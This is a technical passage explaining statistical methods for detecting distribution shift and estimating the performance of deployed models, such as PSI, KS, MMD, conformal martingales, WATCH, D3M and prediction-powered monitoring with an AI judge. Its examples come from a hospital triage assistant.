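The population stability index (PSI) misses any movement inside a bin. Banks usually compute it for one variable at a time, so it also misses changes in how variables combine. If a bin has cases in one sample and none in the other, the formula gives infinity.

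The thresholds also ignore the number of cases. Two samples from the same population rarely have exactly the same shares, and small samples differ more. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the standard result that, for samples of n and m cases from one population, PSI / (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so with no change at all

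average PSI ≈ (B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and 200 cases in each sample, the PSI expected without any shift is about 9 × (1/200 + 1/200), or 0.09. That is almost at the 0.10 alert line, and about 35% of such comparisons would cross it. Very small batches can even reach the upper line of 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues simulated batches of 50 cases in ten equal bins, with a known baseline and no shift, and 23.6% of them did so.

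One remedy is to take the threshold from the chi-square distribution. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold would be about 0.17 with 200 cases in each sample and about 0.003 with 10,000. But a threshold of 0.003 flags changes too small to act on. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a stated tolerance. This tolerance applies to the inputs, unlike the tolerance ε for risk, so the user still has to work out how much input change is acceptable for the model.

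### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test can do without bins. For every value z, it takes the share of old cases at or below z and the share of new cases at or below z, and it reports the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of | F_new(z) − F_old(z) |

The threshold for D depends on the sample sizes, which prevents the many false alarms that PSI produces on small batches. With large samples, however, the test can flag changes too small to matter in practice. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is strong evidence of a change, but hardly any bank would care about a change of that size.

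The KS test needs values with a natural order, so it suits age better than a category such as whether someone applied by phone, online or in a branch. It also examines only one variable at a time. If fever becomes rarer among young patients and more common among old ones, while the overall distributions of age and temperature stay the same, separate KS tests on age and temperature will miss the change. Running many separate tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests.

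### Turning text and images into vectors

To compare letters or X-rays, a monitor first turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. For text, it often uses a sentence encoder, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses such vectors to compare a window of queries sent to a language model with a baseline of ordinary traffic. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses a language model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. It compares the states for a prompt with those for the response, because a mismatch can be a sign of invented content.

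Even a small colour image, 32 by 32 pixels, is a list of 3,072 values. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways to shorten such lists. Principal components analysis keeps the directions in which images vary most; 32 directions accounted for about 80% of the variation in one photograph dataset. An autoencoder is a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and the compressed version serves as the shorter list. The simplest method uses the output of the monitored classifier, which is ten probabilities if there are ten classes.

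Compressing inputs into vectors can hide a change, because many different inputs end up with the same vector. An encoder that mainly captures a letter's topic might give nearly the same vector to "takes warfarin" and "stopped warfarin in May". *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same test can give different results on different representations.

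### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors instead of one number at a time. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (average k within old cases) + (average k within new cases) − 2 · (average k between old and new)

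If the two groups come from the same distribution, an old case is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the terms cancel. Suppose k is 1 for patients in the same age band and 0 otherwise. Moving from a 50/50 split between the two bands to 60/40 then gives 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.02. To judge whether this value is surprisingly large, analysts shuffle the "old" and "new" tags many times and count how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large.

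With a characteristic kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *AgentProv* (2026) explains, so in principle it can detect any difference between the two sets of vectors. In practice, it can miss small changes in a few dimensions when there are many others. The computation also grows with the square of the number of cases, and comparing 10,000 old cases with 10,000 new ones involves about 200 million pairs. In Zakharov and colleagues' timing experiments, MMD ran out of graphics-card memory at sample sizes that their nearest-neighbour test could still handle.

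### A classifier that tells old from new

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, test whether old and new cases differ by training a classifier to tell them apart. They label old cases 0 and new cases 1, shuffle them, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy stays near 50%. With 200 held-out cases, an accuracy above about 56% is significant at the 5% level.

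According to the formula for the test's power, a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones with 55% accuracy has about a 41% chance of detecting the change with 200 held-out cases, and about a 94% chance with 1,000. Holding out more cases leaves fewer for training, and a flexible classifier needs a lot of training data. Chance-level accuracy may therefore mean that the classifier was too weak or had too little data. When the test detects a change, an engineer can look at the cases that the classifier most confidently calls new to help explain it.

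Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on two image datasets with ten kinds of artificial shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class. KS tests on the monitored classifier's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction, did best overall. Given 100 new images, they detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 21% for the classifier trained to tell old images from new ones. With 10,000 images, the KS tests detected 79% and the trained classifier 67%. A hospital can apply this method with little extra computation, since its model already produces the probabilities.

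### False alarms in daily use

Most evaluations run a detector once on each dataset, but Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated daily monitoring with the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features. The study covered PSI, KS, MMD, a classifier test and LSDD (least-squares density difference), which estimates the squared difference between the old and new probability densities. PSI used ten bins and an alert threshold of 0.2. KS, MMD and LSDD used a 5% significance level, and the classifier test raised an alarm at an AUROC of 0.6 or more.

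Each run lasted 30 days, with 50 to 500 cases a day, and Singh repeated it with five random seeds. In the first experiment the daily batches came from the same distribution as the baseline, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30.

| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
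| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the second experiment, Singh raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years, phasing in the change over ten days. The next table shows the share of drift days on which each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | +5 years | +10 | +15 | +20 |
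|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% |
| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| Classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the 20-year shift, KS raised its first alarm after 2.0 days on average, PSI after 2.6 and the classifier after 6.4.

The PSI result matches the theory. With 50 cases a day and a large baseline, a ten-bin feature has an average PSI of about 0.18 even when nothing has changed, and any of the 14 features could exceed 0.2 by chance. Singh recommends PSI only for batches above about 200 cases, but that figure applies to ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, and twenty bins would roughly double the noise.

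The other false-alarm figures look too low. A single test with a true 5% false-alarm rate should raise about 75 alarms in the study's 1,500 drift-free days, but MMD raised about 9. MMD may also have failed to detect any drift because of the set-up. Singh used default kernel settings and mentions no rescaling of the features, and the Adult records include a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands. Differences in that weight could hide a 20-year difference in age.

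The study also leaves the effect of a Bonferroni correction unclear. Its abstract reports that the correction reduced false alarms, but its detailed results are identical with and without it at every batch size. The paper also incorrectly gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, when 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036.

### Betting on how unusual each case is

Daily input tests face the same repeated-testing problem as daily tests of the error rate, and betting solves both. One betting method, the conformal test martingale, first scores how unusual each case is, for example by its distance from the nearest training case. The monitor then ranks each new case's score among the earlier ones. The conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the p-values spread evenly between 0 and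 1. If the new cases are more unusual, small p-values become more common.

The gambler now multiplies her money by 1 + λ(p − 0.5) at each case, choosing λ as −1, 0 or 1 before she sees p. With λ = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. When the p-values are evenly spread, the multiplier averages 1. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at 100 times her starting money therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, as Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retrain or not retrain*.

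The method was tested on models that were trained to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then given red ones. A score that used only the inputs raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Scores that used the prediction errors took between 55 and 720, depending on the model and the score. But the input score would have been just as fast if the models had rated red wine perfectly. The fastest error-based score came from the neural network, whose accuracy fell most on red wine.

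These martingales lose power during a long quiet period because the gambler's money tends to shrink. After a shift, the new cases also join the pool used for ranking, so later ones look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoids this by ranking every case against a fixed reference sample. To limit the gambler's losses, it divides the starting money among many gamblers who begin at different times, so that one begins soon after the shift. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, its detector found shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales did.

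### Mistaking input change for performance change

Suppose patients over 85 go from 10% to 30% of arrivals after the new nursing home opens. The PSI across the two age groups is 0.2 × ln 3 − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27, which is above the threshold for rebuilding the model. If the bed prediction is wrong for 10% of patients in each group, the overall error rate is still 10%, so the shift that set off the alarm is benign.

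Now suppose the prediction is wrong for 28% of patients over 85 and 8% of the others. The baseline error rate is again 10%, but after the shift it is 0.3 × 28% + 0.7 × 8%, or 14%, which is above the hospital's 13% limit. The PSI is 0.27 in both cases.

Rabanser and colleagues found a benign shift in photographs of 100 objects. They trained a classifier on pictures taken between 0° and 175°, then gave it pictures taken from the other side. Their tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

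The opposite error happens when the chest-pain clinic opens. Suppose 20% of arrivals have the kind of chest pain it treats, and the assistant predicts a bed for all of them. In spring, 70% of these patients stayed overnight, so the assistant was wrong for 30%. It was wrong for 5% of the other arrivals, so its overall error rate was 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. Once the clinic opens, only 40% of the chest-pain patients stay, so the assistant is wrong for 60% of them and its overall error rate rises to 16%.

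The same kinds of patient still arrive in the same proportions, so the PSI is 0 apart from sampling noise. KS, MMD and the classifier test detect no change either, even with more data. Monitoring the model's outputs also fails here, because the same inputs produce the same predictions.

### WATCH

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both errors by running two martingales. One uses only the inputs, while the other scores each case by the gap between the prediction and the label, so it can't work until labels arrive.

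When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The monitor then uses these ratios to weight the old cases when it ranks new prediction errors. In the nursing-home example, each old case over 85 gets a weight of 3, and each younger one gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. This compares today's errors with those expected from today's mix of patients. The weighted martingale should grow only if P(y | x) has changed or the weights are wrong, for instance because the new inputs are unlike any old ones.

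WATCH uses the two martingales together to help diagnose a shift. If only the input martingale rises, WATCH treats the shift as mild and adapts to it. If both rise, it diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to. If only the weighted martingale rises, it diagnoses a concept shift.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a mild shift after 500 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for slight changes but did at the most severe level.

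WATCH also detected concept shifts quickly. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, its average delays on three datasets were 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the running risk. Much of that gap closed when both methods used restarting versions that allowed an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases. The delays were then 102, 156 and 143 cases for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for the risk test.

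In WATCH, a shift is "mild" if the weights can account for it, but a mild shift can still be harmful. In the second nursing-home example, the error rate rises from 10% to 14% only because the mix of patients has changed. Accurate weights account for the extra errors, so the monitor raises no alarm. WATCH can widen its prediction intervals to reflect the harder cases, but a hospital with a 13% limit on errors would still need to track the error rate itself.

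### Why test the inputs at all?

Input tests can run on the first day with almost no effort. Some faults are also far easier to see in the inputs than in the error rate. Suppose a software update loses blood-pressure readings, and the share of patients without one jumps from 2% to 30%. A hospital that sees 40 patients a day would then expect about 12 missing readings a day instead of about one. Detecting the resulting rise in errors could take weeks, even if every label arrived the next morning. Kopanitsa's study also pointed to missing and late inputs.

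Inputs can also drift while the error rate stays steady. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect data drift. The study argues for checking inputs where labels are expensive or come from automatic tools. It also found that detection depended heavily on sample size and patient features.

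When experts can label only a few cases, an input alarm can also help choose which ones. Estimating accuracy without labels requires assumptions that the input data cannot confirm. Rabanser and colleagues instead take the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, have an expert label them, and check the monitored model on those. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the cases. The selected cases are the most unusual ones, so a model may fail on them and still do well overall. After the chest-pain clinic opens, no patients look new, so this method cannot identify useful cases to label.

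## Can performance be estimated with few or no correct answers?

Until the hospital learns which patients had pneumonia, it has only the inputs and the assistant's predictions. Several methods estimate the error rate from these, but none can work for every kind of change, however much data it receives.

### Two hospitals with the same data

Suppose two hospitals use the same triage assistant and receive the same mix of patients, so the assistant makes the same predictions with the same confidence at both. Only one hospital has opened the same-day chest-pain clinic. With the figures used earlier, the bed prediction is wrong for 16% of patients at that hospital and 10% at the other.

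Suppose neither hospital has any labels since spring. A label-free method then has identical data from both, so it must give both the same estimate, R̂. If the true error rates are R_A and R_B, then

max( |R̂ − R_A|, |R̂ − R_B| ) ≥ |R_A − R_B| / 2

The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 3 points at one of the hospitals. In the extreme case, yes-or-no predictions are always right at one hospital and always wrong at the other, so any estimate is wrong by at least 50 points at one of them. Collecting data from more patients doesn't help, because the extra data are the same at both hospitals.

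*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this argument. Without further assumptions, the available data determine a model's accuracy on new cases only if they also determine P(y | x) for those cases. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Every label-free method must therefore rely on an assumption about the shift, even if its designers don't state it.

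*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) showed that covariate shift, where P(y | x) stays the same, is not enough for learning a good model for new conditions without new labels. The old and new inputs must also be similar, and some single classifier must do well on both. For example, if a nearby children's hospital closes and children arrive for the first time, P(y | x) may not have changed, but the spring data contain no children from which to learn it.

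When the old data do cover the new patients, performance under covariate shift can be estimated simply by importance weighting, which averages the losses on old labelled cases using the same weights as WATCH. In the nursing-home example where errors are more common among patients over 85, the estimate is 0.1 × 3 × 28% + 0.9 × 0.78 × 8%, or 14%, which is correct. At the hospital with the chest-pain clinic, every weight is 1, and the estimate stays at 10%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and studies the harder case in which the population changes while data quality also declines.

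### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods use the model's own confidence, s(x), which is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If the model is calibrated, answers with 90% confidence are wrong 10% of the time, so

estimated error rate = average of ( 1 − s(x) ) over the new cases

This method, called average confidence, assumes that the model stays calibrated after the shift. The pneumonia example from the first section shows how badly it can fail. When 2% of arrivals have pneumonia, a model that relies on whether patients cough answers "no pneumonia" for everyone and is wrong for 2% of them. Average confidence also gives an error rate of 2%. When pneumonia rises to 10% of arrivals, the model is wrong for 10% of patients, but the estimate rises only to 2.3%, because somewhat more patients cough and the model still gives each coughing patient an 8% chance of pneumonia.

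Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses confidence only to put cases in order. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled baseline cases.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of baseline cases with s(x) below t equals that error rate.
3. Report the share of new cases with s(x) below t as the new error rate.

Suppose the model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 spring patients, and its confidence is below 0.62 for exactly 100 patients. The hospital sets the threshold t at 0.62. If 130 of 1,000 winter patients fall below t, the estimated error rate is 13%. The patients below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the two numbers match in spring. The method can therefore still work when the model is always overconfident, but it assumes that the link between low confidence and error still holds in winter.

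In the 2022 experiments, thresholded confidence was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It also outperformed average confidence in more recent results. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on heart images with artificial shifts, using only the two rarest classes. Average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 15.1 points on average. Temperature scaling, which first uses labelled baseline cases to correct the model's confidence, reduced this error to 9.8 points, and thresholded confidence had an error of 3.2 points. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses confidence signals in a statistical test for a drop in accuracy.

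Thresholded confidence misses errors that a model makes with high confidence. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a classifier trained on it learns to use sex as a clue to hair colour and tends to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. If more blond men appear, errors rise but few of the new cases fall below the threshold. The chest-pain clinic causes the same failure because the model is as confident about the clinic's patients as it was in spring.

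### What a larger benchmark found

Most early tests used artificial changes such as added noise or blur. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 1,444 models and 29 datasets, most of which had natural shifts. For each dataset, it compared a method's ranking of the models with their true ranking by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly right, 0 means no relation and −1 means the order is reversed. The table gives results for thresholded confidence and a method based on agreement among many models.

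| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: artificially corrupted images | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-V2: new photographs collected like the originals | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| NICO++: objects against new backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.932 |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 |
| CheXpert: chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.530 |

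Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. By that standard, thresholded confidence was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. Both failed on the two medical datasets, where agreement tended to rank worse models above better ones. A hospital that used agreement to choose a model could therefore have done worse than by choosing at random.

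The good result on NICO++ fits the theory, since changing the background mostly changes P(x) rather than P(y | x). Yu and colleagues suggest that the failures on groups such as blond men come from misleading associations learned in training. To check this, they tested individual categories of PACS, a set of pictures in four styles, where no such association singled out a group. On these categories, thresholded confidence had correlations between 0.74 and 0.88.

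The benchmark ranks many models on one dataset, while the hospital needs to follow one model over time. A method could rank the models perfectly and still underestimate every error rate by 5 points.

Confidence estimates from language models are also unreliable when the task changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways to estimate confidence from a single answer. On mathematics problems in languages other than those used for calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 for raw token probabilities and 0.08 for the paper's best method. But another version, which adjusts the token probabilities, did worse than the raw probabilities on a new kind of mathematics problem, and its statistical guarantee no longer holds after a shift.

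### Using disagreement between models

Another approach is to train two models separately and estimate their error rate from how often they disagree. This assumes that disagreement tracks error.

For a yes-or-no question, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If each has error rate e and both are wrong together on a share b of cases, then

disagreement rate = 2 · ( e − b )

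This equals e only if b = e/2, that is, if the models share half of their errors. Suppose each model is wrong for 10% of patients and both are wrong for 5%. They disagree on 10%, so the estimate is correct. Then the chest-pain clinic opens, and both models make the same new mistakes on another 6% of patients. The error rate rises to 16%, but the estimate stays at 2 × (16% − 11%) = 10% because the models don't disagree on the new errors.

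*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that gets the effect of many models from one. D3M trains a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output. It then draws many sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual answers. It first does this many times on baseline cases to establish which rates are normal. In use, it raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate on a batch of new cases is higher than, say, 90% of the baseline rates.

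With a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, D3M detected the change to slides from other hospitals in 89% of tests with 10 cases and 99% with 50 cases. For heart-disease records, it detected the change between hospitals in 38% of tests with 10 cases and 69% with 50. The heart-disease results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

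They also tested D3M on hospital ward records, where the model predicted death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included other age groups, its performance fell and D3M detected the change. A hospital would want this pattern, but D3M's guarantees hold only under assumptions about the shift. It would still give the same answer at the two hospitals, one with the clinic and one without.

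Disagreement between classifiers can also cause false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that makes no mistakes, even after the inputs move to a region it rarely saw in training. A second classifier can agree with it on the old data but disagree throughout the new region. A detector that searches for such a second classifier will report a problem even though the first still makes no mistakes.

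### Training a second model to predict errors

Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the running risk to work without new labels. They trained a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs. Predicting errors can be easier than predicting the correct answer. For example, a hospital might know that its model does badly on patients over 85 without knowing how to improve the predictions for them.

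An inaccurate estimator can still separate cases with large errors from cases with small ones, so the method counts the cases with large predicted errors instead of averaging the predictions. It sets two thresholds using labelled baseline cases that were kept out of the estimator's training. A case has a high error if its true error is above q, and the monitor flags it if its predicted error is above q̂. The method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps those where at most 20% of flagged cases are flagged wrongly. It then chooses the pair that flags the largest share of high-error cases.

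After deployment, the monitor can count flagged cases but cannot tell how many of them have high errors. It uses the fact that

P(high error) ≥ P(flagged) − P(flagged, but low error)

Calculating the last term requires labels, so the method uses the term's baseline value instead. Suppose 10% of spring cases had high errors, and the monitor flagged 8% of all spring cases, 7% correctly and 1% wrongly. If it flags 15% of cases in winter, and the share of all cases wrongly flagged has not grown, then at least 15% − 1% = 14% of winter cases have high errors. The monitor then allows for chance variation and limits false alarms in the same way as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

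This guarantee depends on the share of wrongly flagged cases staying at or below its baseline value. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, this condition held only about half the time. When it failed, the share was often less than 1 percentage point above baseline, so the practical effect may be small, but a hospital without labels couldn't measure this share for itself.

The comparison with the 10% baseline is also insensitive, because the monitor misses some high-error cases and so underestimates the current rate. The researchers therefore recommend a second test, which they used for their main results. It compares the 14% with the 7% that the monitor caught correctly in spring. This test is more sensitive, but it can also raise an alarm if the estimator merely starts to catch a larger share of the same errors.

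In the main experiment, the researchers removed part of the training data, such as most cases with high values of one feature, and gradually brought those cases back after deployment. Across four datasets and more than 7,000 such shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators were poor, explaining 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. For each method, a shift counted as harmful if the same kind of detector would have raised an alarm with true labels. The figures therefore measure how much performance each method loses without labels, and the two methods were scored against different lists of harmful shifts.

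In a test of natural shifts in US census data, the researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 1% of them. Missing about half of the harmful shifts may be acceptable for an early warning, but the hospital couldn't treat a lack of alarms as evidence that its assistant still worked.

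The researchers also compared their method with Detectron, an earlier detector that trains a new classifier to disagree with the monitored model on each batch. Before any shift, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests with batches of 100 cases, and the new method raised none. After the shifts, with 3,000 cases, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts and the new method 63%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 2% of the new method's. Detectron looks much better in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark tests, but those included only shifts that made the model worse, so they could not measure false alarms on harmless shifts.

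Like the other label-free methods, the error estimator would miss the effect of the chest-pain clinic. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will detect anything.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few true labels

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that existing methods rely only on evidence from the monitored model, which becomes less reliable under a shift. It adds a second, general-purpose model as an independent source of evidence. A hospital could similarly use a large language model to read each patient's notes and judge whether the triage assistant was right about pneumonia. But the language model also makes mistakes, and the hospital needs some true labels to find out how many.

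*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, combines the judge's answers on many cases with true labels on a few. The judge gives its own answer for each case, called a synthetic label, and counts the monitored model as wrong if it gave a different one. The estimate is

R̂ = J_many + ( T_few − J_few )

J_many is the error rate according to the judge on the unlabelled cases. T_few is the true error rate on the hand-labelled cases, and J_few is the judge's figure for the same cases. The difference in brackets estimates how far J_many is from the true error rate.

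Suppose the judge finds errors in 12% of 10,000 cases. Doctors then review 200 other cases and find the assistant wrong in 15% of them, while the judge finds errors in only 11%. The judge's figure for those 200 cases is 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 11%), or 16%. The uncorrected 12% would have been within the hospital's 13% limit.

The doctors' 200 labels alone give an estimate of 15% with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the judge's only mistakes are the 8 errors it misses among those 200 cases, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The hospital would need about 630 labelled cases to get that precision without the judge.

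A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge again reports 22 errors among the 200 cases, but only 10 of them are real. It has missed 20 errors and invented 12. The correction is still 4 points, but the standard error rises to 2.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. The full method therefore multiplies both of the judge's figures by a number η (eta), which controls how much the estimate relies on it:

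R̂ = η · J_many + ( T_few − η · J_few )

With η = 0, the monitor uses only the true labels. The best value of η depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the true errors, and the monitor estimates it from recent cases. For the poor judge above, the best η is about 0.34, which lowers the standard error to 2.4 points. At that setting, the judge adds almost nothing to the estimate but no longer makes it worse.

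### Why the judge need not be accurate

In each period, the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so the judge's estimate of the error rate has the same expected value in both groups. The formula adds this value once and subtracts it once, which leaves the true error rate. This works even if the judge is biased or answers at random.

At each step t, the monitor averages its estimates so far and subtracts a margin w_t to get a lower bound on the running risk:

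L_t = ( average of R̂ over steps 1 to t ) − w_t

The margin comes from a confidence sequence, so the bound is anytime-valid. The size of the margin depends on how much the estimates have varied. A better judge makes them vary less, which allows a smaller margin and an earlier alarm. However, a single corrected estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, while the confidence sequence requires values between 0 and 1. The monitor therefore has to rescale the estimates, which widens the margin. The judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variation enough to offset this widening.

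The alarm rule and the limit on false alarms are the same as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which uses only true labels. The proof requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy.

The method still depends on how the hospital collects its labels. If doctors review only patients who come back with complaints, the labelled group differs from the unlabelled one, and the judge's figures for the two groups no longer cancel. The same happens if developers trained the judge on the hand-labelled cases, because it will do better on those than on the rest. The monitor must also set η from earlier data, before it processes the current cases.

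### How much time the judge saves

Zhang and colleagues first monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures. A larger network was used as the judge. Each step brought 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the total false-alarm allowance was a generous 25%. The true running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 using true labels alone. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

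The classifier can also act as its own judge by supplying the synthetic labels. Counting errors against these labels would always give zero, because they would be the classifier's own answers. The researchers therefore used a squared loss, which is larger when the classifier is less confident. The alarm was then raised at about step 760, compared with 790 when using true labels alone.

In the second experiment, the researchers monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions on medicine, general knowledge and social situations. They introduced harder questions from step 200. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and 530 without it. Better judges gave earlier alarms, as the next table shows.

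| Judge | Average step of alarm, η fixed at 1 | Average step of alarm, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 as judge, the delay after the crossing was about 170 steps, a third less than the 250 steps with true labels alone. In the image experiment, the delay fell by a fifth, from 200 steps to 160. These savings are useful, but the monitor still needed hundreds of true labels. Stronger judges now exist and should save more. However, a monitor that follows the running risk would still react late after a long period of good performance, even with a perfect judge.

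### When the judge drifts

An AI judge is also a deployed system, so it can drift. Suppose the vendor updates the judge, and the new version is more lenient. The judge's estimate of the triage assistant's error rate falls from 12% to 9%, although the true rate is still 16%. A hospital that relied on the judge alone would think the assistant had improved. Adding the old correction of 4 points would give 13%, which is exactly at the limit and would not raise an alarm.

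New labels correct the estimate. Doctors review 200 new cases and again find errors in 15%, while the updated judge finds them in 8%. The correction is now 7 points, and the estimate is 9% + 7%, or 16%, as before. The prediction-powered monitor updates the correction with new labels at every step, so its false-alarm guarantee still holds when the judge changes. However, the same version of the judge must assess both the labelled and the unlabelled cases. If the judge is updated between the two, the rates at which it is expected to find errors differ and no longer cancel.

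The value of η may also be out of date after an update, since the monitor learned it from the previous version's verdicts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it came from the last 60 steps. An outdated η can delay an alarm, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

A change in the correction is a sign that the judge has drifted, but confirming the drift takes more labels than correcting for it. Even if missed errors are the judge's only mistakes, the rise from 4 to 7 points could easily be chance with 200 labelled cases in each period. A standard statistical test would need about 900 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The hospital can find some changes without new labels by running the judge again on stored cases. If its verdicts on the same notes change by more than its usual random variation, the judge itself has changed, because the patients are the same. But detecting that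 an unchanged judge has begun to miss a new form of pneumonia takes labels from current patients.

How often the hospital collects those labels therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version for labels that arrive only at some steps, and it still raised the alarm sooner than the monitor that used true labels alone. But at steps without labels, it relies on an assumption about how well a label-free signal identifies errors, so the guarantee is no longer assumption-free. If doctors review cases once a quarter and the judge changes the day after a review, the hospital could use the wrong correction for three months.

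## Why have faults in hosted language models been missed, and how can changes be detected?

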